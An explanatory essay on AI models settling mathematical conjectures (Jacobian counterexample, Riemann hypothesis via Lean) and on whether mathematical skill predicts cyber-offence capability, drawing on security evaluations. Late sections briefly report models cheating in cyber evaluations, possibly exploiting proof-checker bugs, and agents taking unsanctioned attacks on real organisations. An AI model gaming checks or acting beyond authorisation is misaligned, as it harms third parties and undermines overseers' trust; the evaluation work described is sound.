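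Lemley and Chew used six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and report that the models sometimes proposed key arguments or produced candidate proofs. So people were using strong models on closely related questions in the autumn, apparently without answering the main one.

The real counterexample does not carry over to whole numbers, even though d whole numbers describe each algebraic integer in a field of degree d. In Q(√2), for instance, a + b√2 could become a + 1000b. If a and b are small, this preserves all coincidences between sums, but it does not preserve products. The numbers 1 + √2 and √2 − 1 have product 1, but they become 1,001 and 999, whose product is 999,999. The two results agree only as remainders on division by 999,998, because 1,000² leaves remainder 2. This is why the counterexample does carry over to arithmetic modulo a large prime.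 Assigning a different prime to each independent factor would preserve products, but the coincidences between sums would disappear.

A new construction in the whole numbers would also need a new prime for each independent multiplicative direction. The number-field sets rely on roughly log N independent units of limited size, where N is the number of elements in the set. The product of the first k primes is roughly k^k, so with k near log N it is about N^(log log N), which is far too large for a box argument to limit the number of sums. Reducing k to about log N/log log N brings the product down to about N.

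Zhang and colleagues proved that below this second level there are no counterexamples. If A has N nonzero elements, each with at most k different prime factors, then the larger of A+A and AA has at least

N²·exp(−C·((k + 1)·log log N + √((k + 1)·log N)))

elements, up to a small adjustment in the double logarithm. This is N^(2−o(1)) whenever k grows more slowly than log N/log log N. Earlier work under the same assumption had reached the exponents 5/3 and then 12/7, with Zhelezov among the authors of the first result and Bloom among those of the second.

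The bound also applies to any large part of A, so in a counterexample made of whole numbers, nearly every element would need at least some fixed multiple of log N/log log N different prime factors. For N = 10^10,000, that ratio is about 2,300, whereas a typical whole number of that size has about ten different prime factors.

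## Claude on conjectures that no one had settled

After the June announcement, readers asked for a test on open problems, where nobody at Anthropic could know the answer. Less than seven weeks later, Alpöge used Claude to refute the Jacobian conjecture, the first such result. In August Claude improved a bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A long list of further theorems followed in December, but without proofs.

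### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map sends each point of space to a point using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) is reversible, because subtracting x² recovers y, but the map that sends x to x² is not, because it sends both 3 and −3 to 9.

The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the map's partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space near a point. It is 1 everywhere for the first example. For squaring it is 2x, which is 0 at x = 0, where the number line folds over. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map folds nowhere and is reversible on a small enough region around any point. The conjecture is that the whole map must then be reversible too, with a polynomial inverse. Ott-Heinrich Keller put the conjecture into its present form in 1939, and Stephen Smale included it in his 1998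 list of 18 problems for the next century.

On 20 July, the day after the football World Cup final, Alpöge posted on X a map of three-dimensional complex space that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking the counterexample takes two calculations. The first is the determinant of the map's nine partial derivatives, where every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2. The second shows that the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The map therefore has no inverse, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every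 higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case remains open.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that several independent mathematicians have verified the counterexample. It does not name them, but anyone with a computer algebra system can repeat the check in seconds.

The human contribution is harder to establish. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem, and Alpöge thanked Fable for working during the match. No prompt, transcript or count of failed attempts appears to be public. A hint about the map's symmetry could have helped a great deal. Dividing x by a number t while multiplying y by t and z by t² multiplies the three output coordinates by t², t and 1/t. Telling the model to search only among maps with such a symmetry would have made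 the search much smaller, and nothing public rules out such a hint.

Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London thought this was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University was less impressed, because he thought a proof would have taught mathematicians far more than one counterexample. Mathew also wanted an explanation: "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". The sum-product disproof offers a general idea, using number fields of growing degree, but the Jacobian formula came without a general idea to explain it.

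### From 41.6 to 67.2 per cent of the zeros

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ... for any complex number s with real part greater than 1. A standard method extends it to every other complex number except 1. Apart from the zeros at negative even numbers, all its zeros have real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is that these other zeros all have real part exactly 1/2.

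The zeros determine how irregularly the primes are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for instance, and the usual estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628. The error of about 130 is well below 1,000, the square root of a million. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root.

The percentage in Claude's August result is a lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line, measured among all zeros up to some height as that height increases. Mathematicians had proved that this share is eventually at least 41.6 per cent, and Claude raised the bound to 67.2 per cent. The other zeros may also lie on the line, but the proof does not show it. Even a bound of 100 per cent would not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up a vanishing share of the zeros, as square numbers do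 among whole numbers.

This bound came out of an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and in the second session, with the 60 or so subagents, it found the result about the share of zeros. Sumner's messages contained no mathematics and were mostly encouragement, such as "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make progress. Similar doubt had kept one solver in June from claiming a correct disproof.

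The subagents checked ideas numerically against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Once Claude had a proof, some of them looked for errors and counterexamples, others searched 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, and others proved it again from scratch. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, about 200 times as many as GPT-5.5 Pro had needed for each correct disproof in Huang's experiment.

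The argument uses a quadratic form, an expression such as x² + y² − z² with positive and negative directions. Zeros on the line give rise to positive directions and zeros off it to negative ones. Claude then bounds the number of directions using two averages. For example, if ten numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 15, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that at least 10²/15 of them, and therefore at least seven, must be positive. The other ingredients came from people. Hugh Montgomery introduced the relevant techniques in 1973, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and several recent papers removed that assumption. Claude combined these papers with work that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000.

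James Maynard of the University of Oxford says in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the problem needed a real new idea, which Claude's proof seems to provide. Andrew Sutherland of MIT sees further evidence that AI can do interesting research beyond solving the specific problems people give it. This fits the record of the run, in which a person chose a famous problem but Claude solved a different one that it had chosen itself.

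Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, studied the proof and wrote a shorter version for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Claude and Eric Easley of Anthropic produced a Lean version, which passes a standard tool's check that it proves the intended theorem. Anthropic published detailed transcripts, so outsiders can inspect this run far more closely than the June one.

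### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Maynard said in August that none of these approaches offered a way to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof that Alpöge announced on 20 November uses a different approach. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 3 rather than 7.

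By Alpöge's account, he and Claude worked on the ideas from early October. He planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, where mathematicians had proved the analogous statement long ago, and he found the corresponding situation for whole numbers. Claude then did much of the technical work. It also suggested chaining together about √X copies of a construction known as a theta lift when studying primes up to X, a step that Alpöge thinks will astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge admits he has little mastery of this part of the theory. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model.

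*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The first and hardest shows that combinations of certain weighted sums over primes and their powers exceed their expected values by no more than about √x throughout some ranges from Y to Y^1.5, with Y arbitrarily large. The second rules out zeros to the right of the critical line, because a zero with real part 0.6, say, would eventually push the sums up to about x^0.6 within such a range. The third rules out zeros to the left, because each would have a mirror image to the right.

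Alpöge released no paper, only a Lean proof with 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. On the same day, Sutherland reported that all the files compiled, that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that independently written checkers accepted it (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A day later, Rubinstein completed separate checks at the University of Waterloo, also without errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared their "full confidence" in the proof (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

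Independent checkers matter because a bug in Lean's own kernel could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner explains that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner therefore created con-leche, a checker that has itself been formally proved correct, and it was among those that accepted the Riemann proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six checkers accepted that version too.

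A checker can't verify that the formal theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, so a person has to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause. The statement about the zeta function comes from Mathlib, where other people had already examined it closely, but the release has its own statements about L-functions. Some L-functions have zeros with real part 0, so the formal statement would be false if it didn't exclude the line where the real part is 0.

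The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, although nobody fully understands the proof yet. An expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously. Michael Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide for the zeta function with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, but the draft still reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Alpöge describes much confusion along the way, but there seems to be no public count of failed attempts.

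### Forty-one statements without proofs

By Monday 7 December, Alpöge had announced that he and an unnamed colleague had settled many more of the main problems of number theory, "heavily heavily using Claude". The best known is the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. The product of the different primes that divide any of them is called the radical. For 1 + 8 = 9, those primes are 2 and 3, so the radical is 6, which is smaller than c. The conjecture limits how much larger c can be than the radical. For every ε > 0, there is a constant K such that c is always less than K times the radical to the power 1 + ε.

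鹭羽 (2026) reports in *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界* that Alpöge's version gives a formula for K. An explicit constant makes the statement testable. For example, 2 + 3^10·109 = 23^5 has radical 15,042, so for ε = 0.1 any K below 163 would be wrong. The list also includes effective forms of theorems by Klaus Roth and Gerd Faltings. Faltings proved that certain equations have only finitely many rational solutions, but his proof gives no bound on their size. With an effective version, a computer could in principle find them all.

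The release consists of 41 Lean files that state theorems, according to *Levent Alpöge* (Hunt, 2026), which relies on a summary prepared for the website alphaXiv. The word "sorry" stands in place of each proof and makes Lean accept the statement provisionally, with a warning. Lean would accept 1 + 1 = 3 in the same way, so the files provide no evidence that the theorems are true. They do specify exactly what Alpöge and the colleague say they can prove, and checkers can later compare a proof with them.

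Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) describes mathematicians on X responding as though history had been made. They had some reason to, since Alpöge had released a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis less than three weeks before. That proof could be checked on the day he announced it, but as of 8 December no proof of anything on the new list was public.

### Was the June run a good predictor?

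| Case | Answer known? | Who chose the problem | Human contribution | How people can trust it | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-product, June | Yes | Alpöge | Harness; no mathematical help reported | Short proof; independent human disproof | One unclaimed attempt released, no count |
| Jacobian, July | No | Mathew suggested it | Undisclosed | Direct calculation | None reported |
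| Zeta zeros, August | No | Sumner chose the hypothesis, Claude the bound | Encouragement | Human experts and Lean | 650 ideas |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | No | Alpöge | Overall plan and several main ideas | Lean, with several independent checkers | No count |
| List of December | No | Alpöge and a colleague | Not separated from Claude's | No public proof | None reported |

The June run correctly suggested that Claude could settle famous conjectures whose answers nobody knew. The Jacobian result is the most similar to that run, because it was also a disproof and came from a model that Anthropic places in the same class as Mythos. The result makes it less likely that Claude succeeded in June only because a human disproof already existed. It also supports Sholto Douglas's claim of an "overhang", since a model already in use disproved a conjecture from 1939 as soon as someone thought to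 ask. That support would be stronger if Alpöge had disclosed what he told the model.

How often Claude succeeds is still unknown. The 650 failed ideas all come from one project, and Anthropic has not said how many other open problems its staff have tried.

In one respect, the later results went further than the June result suggested. The June result was a counterexample, whereas the August and November results are proofs, and the November proof settles what many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in mathematics.

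Sumner's request in August closely resembled the June method. Many copies of Claude were given a bare problem and no mathematical help, and they did not solve it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months later, from weeks of joint work between Claude and the number theorist Alpöge. Alpöge's guidance may explain the success, but a stronger model could also explain it, and nobody has reported running the later model on the problem without such guidance.

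Claude's refereeing decided when the June run was over, but it also remains largely untested as the final check on a result. For the later results, people relied on a direct calculation or on Lean. After its subagents reviewed the August proof, Claude recommended that a human number theorist check it.

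## Mark Chen's comparison between proving theorems and finding software vulnerabilities

Mark Chen of OpenAI replied to Alpöge's thread. He wrote that when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, he had reasoned that models able to prove 80-year-old theorems should also be able to find vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use), and that they did. The 80-year-old problem was presumably the unit distance conjecture. Chen supposed that Anthropic's researchers were now reasoning in reverse, from finding vulnerabilities to proving theorems. If Chen is right, a result like Claude's disproof is also evidence of what a model could do to the world's software.

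### Security in April, mathematics in May

When Anthropic introduced Mythos to the public, it mainly emphasised the model's security skills. On 7 April 2026 it announced a preview version together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave about 50 organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had survived for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD. The system card published the same day has a seven-page chapter on cybersecurity. The card's only heading about mathematics is for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition, and that section is about a page long.

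Chen described his reasoning as starting from OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, but OpenAI announced that result on 20 May, six weeks after Mythos appeared. No public source gives the date when OpenAI's model produced the proof, so Chen may have known of it in early April, or he may have compressed the events to fit a short post.

He also described his prediction only in June, after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done well in security tests. He had known since April, from Anthropic's announcement, that a language model could find such flaws, which made it easier to predict that other strong models could too.

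The dates better fit the reverse inference, from skill at security to skill at mathematics. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, twelve weeks before OpenAI's announcement, and by April they knew how good it was at security. But they didn't report that Mythos could disprove the unit distance conjecture until after OpenAI had published its own disproof. If they did reason from security to mathematics, they did it late, and OpenAI's success would have been reason enough to try the problem anyway.

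### A flaw as a counterexample

The best argument for Chen's inference is that both tasks suit a long search with a reliable check at the end. A model can try hundreds of approaches and needs only one to work, provided that there is a way to tell success from failure.

Finding a vulnerability most closely resembles disproving a conjecture by counterexample. The claim that a program is secure covers every input it could receive, so one input that breaks the program refutes it. Chen wrote about proving theorems, but the results that OpenAI and Anthropic had in early June were disproofs by counterexample. Proving that something holds in every case is more like proving that a program has no flaws, which is a different and usually much harder task than finding one.

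The checks are not equally good, however. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw. It suggests that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it is so good at developing exploits, since a working exploit shows that the flaw is real. The Jacobian counterexample has a similarly good check, but Claude's sum-product disproof does not, because a reader has to judge the argument.

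The tasks also differ in what a model needs to know and do. The unit distance problem required class field theory, and GPT-5.5 Pro disproved the sum-product conjecture without any tools in Huang's runs. In security work, a model usually has to read large amounts of code, run programs, and react to what they do.

A security team gains from every additional flaw, and flaws range from trivial to critical, so a fairly weak model can be useful. A mathematician who wants to settle a particular conjecture gains little from an argument with one missing step. For this reason too, finding vulnerabilities is weaker evidence that a model can prove theorems than the reverse. According to Epoch AI, the start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, but nobody has reported such a model disproving an 80-year-old conjecture. Recognising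 a flaw in code that somebody has picked out is easier than finding it, but the example shows how little a model may need to do to be credited with finding vulnerabilities.

Cryptography lies between the two fields, because the security of a cipher is largely a mathematical question. In late July Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had discovered cryptographic weaknesses, using $100,000 worth of tokens. Days later OpenAI reported solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each for less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, compares the two announcements and points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. By the summer each company had shown results in the other's field, as one would expect from Chen's argument. Without knowing the failures as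 well, we can't tell from either announcement how strong the models were in either field.

### Do scores in different fields rise together?

A more systematic way to test the inference is to compare many models on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to predict scores from a single number C for each model's capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

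1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and slope 4, the formula gives GPT-4 about 3 per cent and GPT-5 about 65 per cent. The formula is the same whether the benchmark is about algebra, programming or general knowledge.

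The formula fits the data surprisingly well. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions account for 81 per cent of the variation in scores on average.

They also compared capability with the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. This comparison is closer to Chen's question because one of the predictors was FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics. FrontierMath accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with 85 per cent for the general capability number. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, did worse than guessing the average. Only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured task length, so Ho and colleagues warn against reading much into the FrontierMath result.

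Newer studies have also found that benchmark scores are correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied methods from intelligence testing to 39 models and 14 benchmarks and found a strong "positive manifold", the psychologists' term for abilities that all correlate positively. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 1 would mean that both benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

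Much of this agreement arises because models improve over time. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, will rank below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on practically any test, so a dataset that includes both will show high correlations even between unrelated skills. Chen was comparing models released within weeks of each other, and Epoch AI notes that benchmarks can disagree much more about such models.

Some studies find only one to three underlying abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this partly to test collections that are too narrow, one of which was mostly reasoning and mathematics. Such a collection can show that performance in one kind of mathematics predicts performance in another, but it gives little evidence about fields it hardly covers.

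Claude models are a known exception to the general pattern, which complicates Chen's comparison. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component in the scores and a much smaller one, of borderline significance, that combines strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and mathematics. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* confirmed that nearly all generations of Claude did better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general level would suggest. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since it was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anyone who predicted an earlier Claude model's software ability from its mathematics would have guessed too low, and too high when predicting the other way.

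Even a perfect correlation would not show that mathematical skill produces security skill, because larger training runs and better training methods could raise both. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's security skills to its abilities in coding and reasoning, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had not originally trained the model for security. That supports some transfer between fields, but coding is much closer to security than number theory is, and Anthropic's explanation covers mathematics only under "reasoning". To isolate the effect of mathematics, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with extra mathematics, and compare their security scores. The public evaluations compare only finished models.

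### Mythos and GPT-5.5 in security tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level exercises that required it to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

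AISI also uses simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the range.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined these with results from about fifteen security benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit development, and calculated how far each model was ahead of the trend since early 2025.

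| Measure | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" completed | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower", another range, completed | 0 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Months ahead of trend (90% interval) | close to GPT-5.5 | 7 (3 to 13) | 3 (1 to 5) |

With only ten attempts, a gap as large as 6 to 3 would appear by chance more than a third of the time even if the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at "The Last Ones". The broader index and the second range are better evidence that Mythos was ahead. Neither range has active defenders or penalizes a model for setting off an alarm, so AISI does not claim that either model could attack a well-protected network. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes a success rate alone harder to interpret.

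Both models were ahead of the security trend, and both also disproved the sum-product conjecture (GPT-5.5 in its Pro version), as Chen would predict. But two models are a very small sample, and these two were among the strongest general models of the spring, so they would probably have done well in almost any field. It is also impossible to tell whether the model that was better at security was also better at mathematics, because Anthropic has published no success rate to compare with Huang's for GPT-5.5 Pro.

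The pace of improvement gives some further support. AISI estimated in February that the length of security tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Results from the research organisation METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. The similar rates again link security to programming, but there is no comparable estimate for research mathematics.

A company's precautions can hide this connection, as they do in later models. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that Mythos 5 is its strongest model on security tasks. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect such tasks and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8, so it scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on them. An outsider who tested only Fable 5, the model behind the Jacobian counterexample, would find it strong at mathematics and unremarkable at security, and might wrongly conclude that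 the two abilities were no longer linked.

### 37,966 findings and 217 fixes

Exercises with known answers are only a stand-in for flaws in software that people use. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April, and 262 per cent more in May.

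The increase does not necessarily mean that Mythos was much better at finding flaws than earlier models. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and with that much extra searching an older model might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a clear advance in exploit development, but that its advantage in discovery was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. The companies with access were more enthusiastic. Palo Alto Networks claimed that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

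Anthropic also keeps a public list of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. The security company VulnCheck has followed the list since it appeared.

| | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) gives the September figures, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the November ones. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of the flaws either fixed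 or waiting with a maintainer had a recorded repair.

VulnCheck sells security information and has its own interest in the comparison. The German website KIberblick accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but disputes another part. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the ledger covers only open-source software and omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The figure of 217 is therefore a minimum for the whole project.

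Repairs are also a poor measure of the model's ability. A maintainer, often a volunteer, has to understand each report, then write and release a fix, so a correct report can wait for months. The number of findings can overstate the model's ability, since it includes claims that no outsider has confirmed. Anthropic puts its rate of true positives at 94.2 per cent, but curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. The 442 entries that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities are a more reliable count. They make up about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting two of them. These entries support the second half of Chen's sentence, that the models found vulnerabilities, but they don't show how many an earlier model would have missed.

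Mathematics has so far avoided the worst of this backlog, because no volunteer has to repair anything once a program has checked a Lean proof. A program can also confirm that a software flaw exists, but nobody is safer until someone fixes it.

### Testing a model before its release

If ability in one field predicts ability in another, a developer whose unreleased model settles an old conjecture has a reason to test the model's security skills before giving anyone else access. In February, Anthropic acted on a more general signal, early training results that suggested Mythos Preview would be very capable overall. Because it feared damage to its own systems, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely, the first time it had done this for any model.

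The inference is much less safe as a reason to skip a test. Claude has historically done worse in mathematics than in software, so a mediocre mathematics score could have hidden considerable skill with code. A surprising success should therefore lead to more tests, but a failure elsewhere should not remove any. Skipping a necessary security test is also the more serious mistake, because it could put a dangerous tool into general circulation, while running an unnecessary one wastes some computing time.

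Tests also need to use the right model version and computing budget. Someone who had tested only the early version of Mythos Preview would have put it level with GPT-5.5. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges and expected scores to keep rising beyond that. According to its July summary of work on computing budgets, higher limits change both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A developer who uses a large computing budget for a mathematical problem but a small one for security tests will underestimate how closely the two abilities are related. Ability should also be tested without safeguards like Fable 5's, and the safeguards should be tested separately.

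Testing a model's cyber abilities is itself risky. During what AISI calls a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack. If a mathematical result suggests that a model may be unusually good at security, evaluators should secure the test environment before testing it.

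This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because a company cannot add a classifier to copies it no longer controls. AISI found in July that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the security performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held, open models would have reached Mythos Preview's April level between August and November 2026.
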